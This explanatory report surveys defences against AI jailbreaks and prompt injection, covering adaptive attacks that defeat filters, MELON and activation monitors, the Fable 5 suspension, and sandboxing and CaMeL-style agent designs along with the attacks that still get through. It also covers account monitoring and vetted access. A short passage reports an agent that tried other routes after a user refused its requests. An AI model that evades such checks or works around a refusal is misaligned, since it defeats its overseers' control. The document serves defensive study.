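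Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against the first two prompt defences. These low rates did not predict how well the defences would hold up.

MELON tries to detect planted instructions by running an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the user's request can't have caused them, so a document the tools returned probably did. The automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, because some planted instructions happened to work only in the first run. Once it knew how MELON worked, it could write instructions designed to stay inactive in the second run.

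Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on attackers' computing power, and they let the automated attack on the filters see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but not how hard it would be for a criminal to break them. The filters were also mostly small classifiers trained on known attacks, and Anthropic's system was not among them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time, so a defence that withstands an automated attack may still fail against human attackers.

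Work published in 2026 has mostly supported these findings. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences when the attacker could try again. On one of the two models tested, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the replies, so some of what looks like adaptation may just be the effect of more attempts.

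Defences that monitor a model's internal activity can fail too. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for ways to get a harmful answer while keeping that activity harmless-looking. These attacks need access to the model's weights, so they threaten open-weight models more directly than closed services.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result for a narrow problem, because the operator knows exactly what the secrets are and can program the check to look for them. Nobody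 could write a similar list of every dangerous piece of chemistry advice. Limits on an agent's permissions also operate outside the model, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have mostly tested these newer defences on fixed attacks too.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* benchmark keeps its attacks private so that they stay out of training data, but like any fixed list of attacks, it can't adapt to a new filter. In the benchmark's November 2026 results, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

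### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. In the month before, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards. In its launch post, it called the safeguards robust enough for general release but stricter than ideal.

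The cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as writing exploits for a security test. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only low-risk requests.

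Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic complied but disagreed, calling the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later said that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers almost no extra help. But Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the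 comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Attackers might have got more help from Fable 5 by using the same technique on harder software.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls, so the dispute was probably more about how serious one failure was than about the safeguards' overall strength.

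### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

No agreed standard existed for settling that question. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
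- breadth, or how many different tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner can find the flaw.

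By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would presumably be rated CJS-0 or close to it. The government might have reached a different rating by comparing Fable 5 with the tools a typical attacker uses rather than with every available tool. The scale makes such disagreements easier to state, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and a developer has an interest in choosing a high one.

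Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, complains that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't promise to act (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). A severity scale run by the whole industry could help a little. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

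### What a fast patch achieves, and who pays for it

A patch stops people from copying a known technique, but without one the technique can still work on later models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skilled attackers got past the new model's safeguards at least 98% of the time in every area tested.

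Speed matters because a jailbreak is useful to attackers only until the developer fixes it. If the developer learns of *r* serious jailbreaks a month, and each takes *t* months to fix, the average number open at any time is

*r* × *t*.

If a developer learns of two jailbreaks a month and takes half a month to fix each, an average of one is open at any time. If each fix takes a day, the average falls to about 0.07. These averages exclude jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which stay open, and that is one reason to make reporting easy. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports about Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock.

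The 99% figure describes one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. Testers who used many methods provide better evidence for Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests with 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts, in which Fable 5 was one of the models that held out. FAR.AI's cost estimate for such a model is only a lower limit, since the tests may have missed a universal jailbreak.

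If Anthropic is right about the technique, this patch probably had little direct security benefit. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The patch's main effect may have been to get the model back into use.

Honest users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and when it returned, the new classifier interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Each interruption also moves the task to a weaker model, which may be easier to hijack, as Opus 4.8 was in the coding tests of Fable 5.1.

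Developers can later reduce the number of harmless questions a filter blocks, but this takes longer than adding a block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic built it by rewriting the rules with expert advice and generating new training data.

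Most of the earlier blocks had therefore stopped requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't say how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model less safe. After the update, Fable 5 still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional drug research. A better classifier can't fully solve that problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may ask the same question.

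## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters make it less likely that hostile text will hijack an agent, but an attacker can keep trying. Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and build the agent so that they can't do much damage.

If an agent meets *n* hostile documents, each hijacks it with probability *s*, and a hijacking does harm *R* on average, the expected harm is

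*n* × *s* × *R*.

Filters reduce *s*, and limits on the agent reduce *R*. An attacker can often raise *s* again with better wording or more attempts, but no wording will extract a file that the agent's software can't open. Such a limit guarantees protection instead of only making an attack less likely to succeed, but it protects only what it covers and fails if someone sets it wrongly.

### Least privilege and isolation

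Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security agency wrote with five partner agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's. If the agent could prepare payments but not approve them, the same attack would do much less harm.

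Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and restricted network access. A sandbox protects what is outside it, but not what the agent can reach through its permitted tools, so a hijacked agent with a working payment tool can still send money to a thief. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test of isolation with seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. The test used 249 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time without isolation and 48% of the time when the agent was isolated but could still call every function.

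Progent, a system from 2025, applies least privilege to each tool call. A model turns the user's request into rules, such as which account may receive money, and ordinary code checks every call against them. Its developers reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, LaunchSafe, a company that builds similar tools, repeated the test with a small open-weight model, and attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to trick the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, but it was a single handmade attack and may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

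Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that works through a command line, because that one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that adapting Progent and another system, CaMeL, to such agents did not clearly reduce attacks. The adapted Progent also cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These were the researchers' own adaptations, so other versions might do better.

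### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for deciding when an agent has too much power. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input;
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The worst injections need all three, because the attacker has to get hostile text to the agent, use the agent to reach something valuable, and then have it act on what it finds or send it out. The accountant's assistant that leaked the payroll file had all three. Removing A would mean letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders. Removing B would mean denying it access to the accountant's files and inbox. Removing C would mean letting it send messages only to trusted recipients, or having the accountant check each message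 first.

It is not always obvious whether an agent has property C. An agent that only browses the web can leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it. For a travel assistant with access to private data, Meta therefore suggests blocking any address the agent has constructed itself.

An agent can also change its combination of properties partway through a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

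Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Agents that follow the rule can still cause harm. One with only A and B can give its user a false summary, and one with only A and C can send spam.

### Sending a file to an address in an email

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that lets an agent use untrusted data without following instructions contained in it. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025) explains the newer design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

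Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Send Bob the budget file. His address is in his last message."

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's last message, finds an address in it, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
2. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the message and labels it as untrusted.
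3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. The address inherits the message's label, because it came from the message. The budget gets a label that lists who may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows this recipient to have the budget, the file goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the action or asks the user.

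Suppose the message also contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that fetches the payroll file.

A cleverer attacker would write "Bob's new address is…" and give their own. The second model might return that address, and the program would then try to send the budget there. Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL's policy check should catch it, because the attacker isn't on the list of permitted readers.

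But the check would also stop the file if Bob really had changed his address, because the labels show where an address came from, not whether it belongs to Bob. In this case CaMeL asks the user whether to send the file, so the user's answer determines whether the theft succeeds.

### Attacks that remain

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add a new action to the plan. The data can still affect which planned actions the agent takes, so a false report of a closed airport could lead it to cancel a trip.

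The guarantee also doesn't cover text that misleads the user. A poisoned document can produce a false summary, and Debenedetti and colleagues state explicitly that CaMeL doesn't aim to prevent this. They also showed that private data could leak indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker triggers. An outsider who can see whether a program stopped may learn something about the data it was handling, even if the program never sends that data.

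The labels can be wrong. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a hostile paragraph gives that text the authority of a request. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its intended scope succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In later tests, other researchers found a much larger drop in completed tasks.

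| Test | CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test, under attack | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| Banking tasks, policies off | 66.7% | 75% for Randori |
| Banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% | 75% for Randori |
| All 97 AgentDojo tasks, no attack | 29.9% | 60.8% for SecureClaw |

The banking results are for GPT-5.2 and come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The last row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's published code for the comparison. Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, and the tests used different models and settings, so no single figure can be taken as CaMeL's overall effect on performance.

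Turning on the policies nearly halved the number of banking tasks completed, but it stopped very few extra attacks. On GPT-5.2, one of 240 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 231 succeeded with them on. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so separating the two models was enough to stop it. The policies matter most for attacks such as the false address, which use an action already in the plan.

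An agent can be secure simply because it does nothing. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. The model often failed to write the complete program that CaMeL needs, so a model better at programming might have completed more tasks.

Computer use makes planning harder, because the plan has to allow for whatever may appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for desktop tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. With more branches, hostile content on the screen can also steer the agent towards a wider range of permitted actions.

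### Later systems

Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tests its program in a simulated world before running it in the real one, so errors caused by hostile data can't influence how it rewrites the program. The planning model can also approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has seen any of that data. Without these approvals, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

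Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Using labels to block this attack would also block the same task with a genuine file. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside their system's scope.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

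The new system sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter enforces the separation. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new system. Most of this improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 withstood every attack and Claude Fable 5 failed only 1.5% of the time, so results on these fixed attacks are little evidence of how much the newest models gain.

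In a separate test of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data policies, and adding them might have made more tasks fail.

The extra computation varies widely between defences. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.60 million for Progent. On their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that an agent with Task Shield, which uses another model to check each action against the user's request, took about three times as long as an undefended agent. An agent with Progent took 21% less time, but only because it gave up on many tasks early.

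Companies have adopted sandboxes more readily than designs like CaMeL. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they mostly rely on users or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model to approve actions. Using a model may be convenient, but an attacker could fool it too, so it makes harm less likely but doesn't guarantee a limit on what a hijacked agent can do.

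### Agents that need all three powers

One objection to the Rule of Two is that a useful assistant needs all three properties. For example, people want an email assistant to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies.

One option is to narrow each of the agent's permissions. An accountant's AI assistant, for example, could read any email but open only the files for the current job, and it would need the accountant's approval to email anyone except colleagues. If hijacked, it could still send a colleague the wrong file, but it couldn't send payroll data to a stranger without approval. The accountant would have to approve messages to new clients, but there may be only a few of these a week.

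Narrow powers suit an assistant with a predictable job much better than a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who accept this limitation and propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. Meta also concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

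The objection therefore holds for the most ambitious agents, which require either accepting more risk or having someone check the dangerous steps.

### Approving without reading

User review helps only if people pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These reports can't show how often user review works, since an attack that a user stops may never be reported.

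Refusing an agent's requests may not be enough to limit what it does. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and then watched the agent try another way. They couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit they had meant to set.

Asking a user to approve fewer actions can make approval safer. Suppose an agent asks about all 200 of its actions in a day, and its tired user catches 20% of the dangerous ones. If the agent instead asks about only 30 actions, which include 90% of the dangerous ones, and the user catches 70% of those, the user stops 63% of all dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports the same pattern, with safety highest when the system sends only some of the risky actions to a person.

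Sandboxes can reduce how often an agent asks its user for approval, because software can automatically allow harmless actions inside them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, and the protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly.

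*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that systems like CaMeL are still worthwhile when they need human judgement, because they can ask people to make narrower decisions. "Send the budget to this new address, which came from an email?" is much easier to judge than "Allow this command?"

An approval also has to match what the agent then does. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that separates planning, checking, execution and auditing. Each approval works once, and only for the exact action about to run. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If those refusals led users to turn the checks off, they would lose much of the protection.

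### The May 2026 guidance

On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to start with limited access and expand it gradually.

The people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. These should include actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs of their own actions, since a hijacked agent could use either ability to hide or extend an attack.

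The ASD's ACSC guidance gives no measurements of how much each step reduces harm, and some of its advice would rule out many of the uses that companies want most. Its introduction notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are sensitive and not low-risk. For organisations that use agents there anyway, the guidance prioritises containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

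## Monitoring accounts and restricting access

A customer can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Filters do little to stop this because they check one exchange at a time, and limits on an agent do little because they mostly protect the person using it. A developer has to examine what an account does over time to find such a customer, and then decide what that person may use.

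### What an account's history can show

Someone might ask a model on Monday how companies usually format staff email addresses, on Wednesday for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and on Friday for a web page with a login form. Office workers make such requests every day, but if all three come from one account and concern the same unsuspecting company, they look like preparation for stealing passwords. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time couldn't block them without also blocking the office workers' requests. The dating studio's deception was likewise invisible in any single chat.

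A detector can also misjudge an account's risk if it relies on the number of hacking techniques the account has used. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score of 100 to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 catalogued hacking techniques, but so did dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk ones used more. The group stood out because its AI agent carried out one stage of the attack after another and decided for itself what to do next. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect that pattern.

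According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, cases come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who they were. They then ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, and they don't require any judgement about intent. At 100 requests a day per account, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts at a jailbreak would take 100 days with one account, but one day with 100 accounts. Rate limits, like bans, are therefore more effective when new accounts are harder to open.

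### A thousand malicious conversations in 100 million

Imagine a service with 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 malicious conversations

and

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent ones.

Only about one flag in 100 is correct. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, the service would need over 1,000 full-time reviewers. If it banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban about 100 innocent customers for each attacker.

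Catching every malicious conversation would add only ten correct flags a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would help far more, because only about 1,000 innocent conversations would be flagged each day and roughly half of all flags would be correct. A second check could have much the same effect. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, staff would have about 1,940 cases to review a day, enough work for 20 people. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

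Automatic action makes more sense when a mistake does little harm. Blocking one answer or asking for identification is a nuisance to an innocent customer, but a ban could make them lose their work.

Counting each account's flags over a month also helps distinguish attackers from innocent customers. Suppose 100 million customers have 30 conversations each in a month, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate. If false alarms were independent, about three million innocent customers would get at least one flag, but only about 400 would get three or more. An attacker with ten malicious conversations would get at least three flags about 95% of the time, even if the detector caught only half of malicious conversations.

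The weak point is the assumption of independence. A virologist or a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) might trigger the detector every day and look more suspicious than a careful criminal. Because they ask for the same things as attackers, collecting more of what they type may not help, but evidence about who they are might.

### How Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos

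Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and only customers Anthropic has vetted can use it. Fable's extra safeguards reduce performance only slightly in some ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 outside partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations would use an early version to find flaws in important software. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened applications for the three tiers of access described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

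| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

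Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. They also need evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or a published vulnerability report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

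Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in all three tiers, and approval doesn't turn off the biology safeguards. Someone who stole an approved penetration tester's account would therefore get help with hacking but not with pathogens.

Biologists have a separate programme because Fable's filters still limited most of them to the weaker Opus models in August. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and its *Expanding support for scientists* said that month that the company had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

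### OpenAI's and Google's schemes

OpenAI started with a more open approach. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work.

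OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting round a login:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialist model, with Daybreak Red: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue users get almost none of this help, because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even without the filters. In the Red tier the model seldom refuses, so safety depends much more on whom OpenAI admits and how well it monitors them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small number of approved customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This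 might limit the damage if the agent itself goes too far, but it wouldn't stop a user who lies about what they are allowed to test.

OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, name a person responsible for insider threats, and commit to reporting suspected misuse within 24 hours. A separate application covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

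Google applies some of its access restrictions to individual tools. In 2025, it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals, and its AI co-scientist to research groups through a trusted-tester programme. Academics who want the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, have to apply to Google DeepMind. Restricting access by tool suits specialised tools, but it doesn't help a security researcher whose general-purpose model keeps refusing legitimate work.

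### Who gets in, and how quickly

The companies' programme pages give requirements and target times, but not the number of applicants or refusals. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon, under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme. Such an easy approval doesn't show how the process treats people with fewer credentials. There is demand for less-restricted access, though. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

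Figures on refusals by country and type of applicant would show whether vetting is fair. To judge whether it is safe, outsiders would also need to know how many approved users the companies later ban.

### Stolen keys, resellers and false identities

A criminal can sell a stolen API key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, and the provider's records will point to the owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a custom tool to rotate between them so that the activist's traffic blended in with the owners' own. This makes account monitoring much less effective, because each account shows only a fragment of the campaign, mixed with legitimate use.

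Short-lived keys limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen one. Anthropic's verified customers have to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic won't allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week. OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to use hardware security keys since 1 September. Those who don't comply go back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

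Resellers buy stolen keys and sell access through them, switching to a new key when one runs out. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' real Claude credentials. The group then sold those credentials to other resellers. Banning an account whose credentials were stolen may cut off the victim while barely inconveniencing the reseller.

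Banned users can also open new accounts. Anthropic found one criminal using bots to sign up for exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal used paid services to solve the puzzles meant to stop bots, and used automation to pass identity checks. The criminal also sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed a real identity check, then took over the verified session once the victim had completed it. An identity check can therefore confirm that a real person was present without confirming who will use the account.

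Knowing a user's true identity reveals little about their intent, because an attacker's background may look like that of a promising security researcher. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate rewards for reporting bugs to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, and one had interned at a security company.

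Approved organisations can also leak access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model through one of them. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but a leak becomes more likely as more organisations are approved. If each of 200 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%.

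A banned user can go to another provider or download an open-weight model, which has no account to ban. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Vetted access therefore mostly gives defenders a head start. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in one operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control. Finding such flaws early helps a lot if maintainers can fix them in time, but much less if the reports pile up.

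### Sharing warnings between companies

If companies share what they know about attackers, a ban at one can help the others. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic also publishes technical traces of some operations, such as the internet addresses that attackers used.

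AI companies receive information about misuse from outside groups as well as sharing it. Anthropic found the Russian operation that supplied material to a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project. The investigators could see the broadcasts and Anthropic could see how the operator prepared them, so each had evidence that the other lacked.

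Attackers can change an internet address in minutes, so a shared list of addresses soon goes out of date. Descriptions of how a group of attackers works should last longer, but they also fit more innocent people. Sharing names or identity documents would be harder to evade, but much more dangerous when a company is wrong. If only one flag in 100 is correct, companies that acted on each other's unreviewed flags could shut innocent people out of several services. Sharing only cases that an investigator has confirmed would be safer.

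### Privacy, fairness and competition

Account monitoring raises a privacy objection because it requires a company to keep conversations and sometimes let staff read them. This exposes customers' secrets to the company and to anyone who breaks into it. But without stored data, investigators can't connect requests made days apart. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may be too short to catch someone who spreads a project over several months.

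Some customers with an existing exemption can use Mythos for their own security work without Anthropic keeping their data. As a compromise, Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring that runs on conversations stored in the customer's own systems. This would reduce the loss of privacy, though a dishonest customer might try to tamper with the stored records.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting unfairly favours companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on cannot. AI companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

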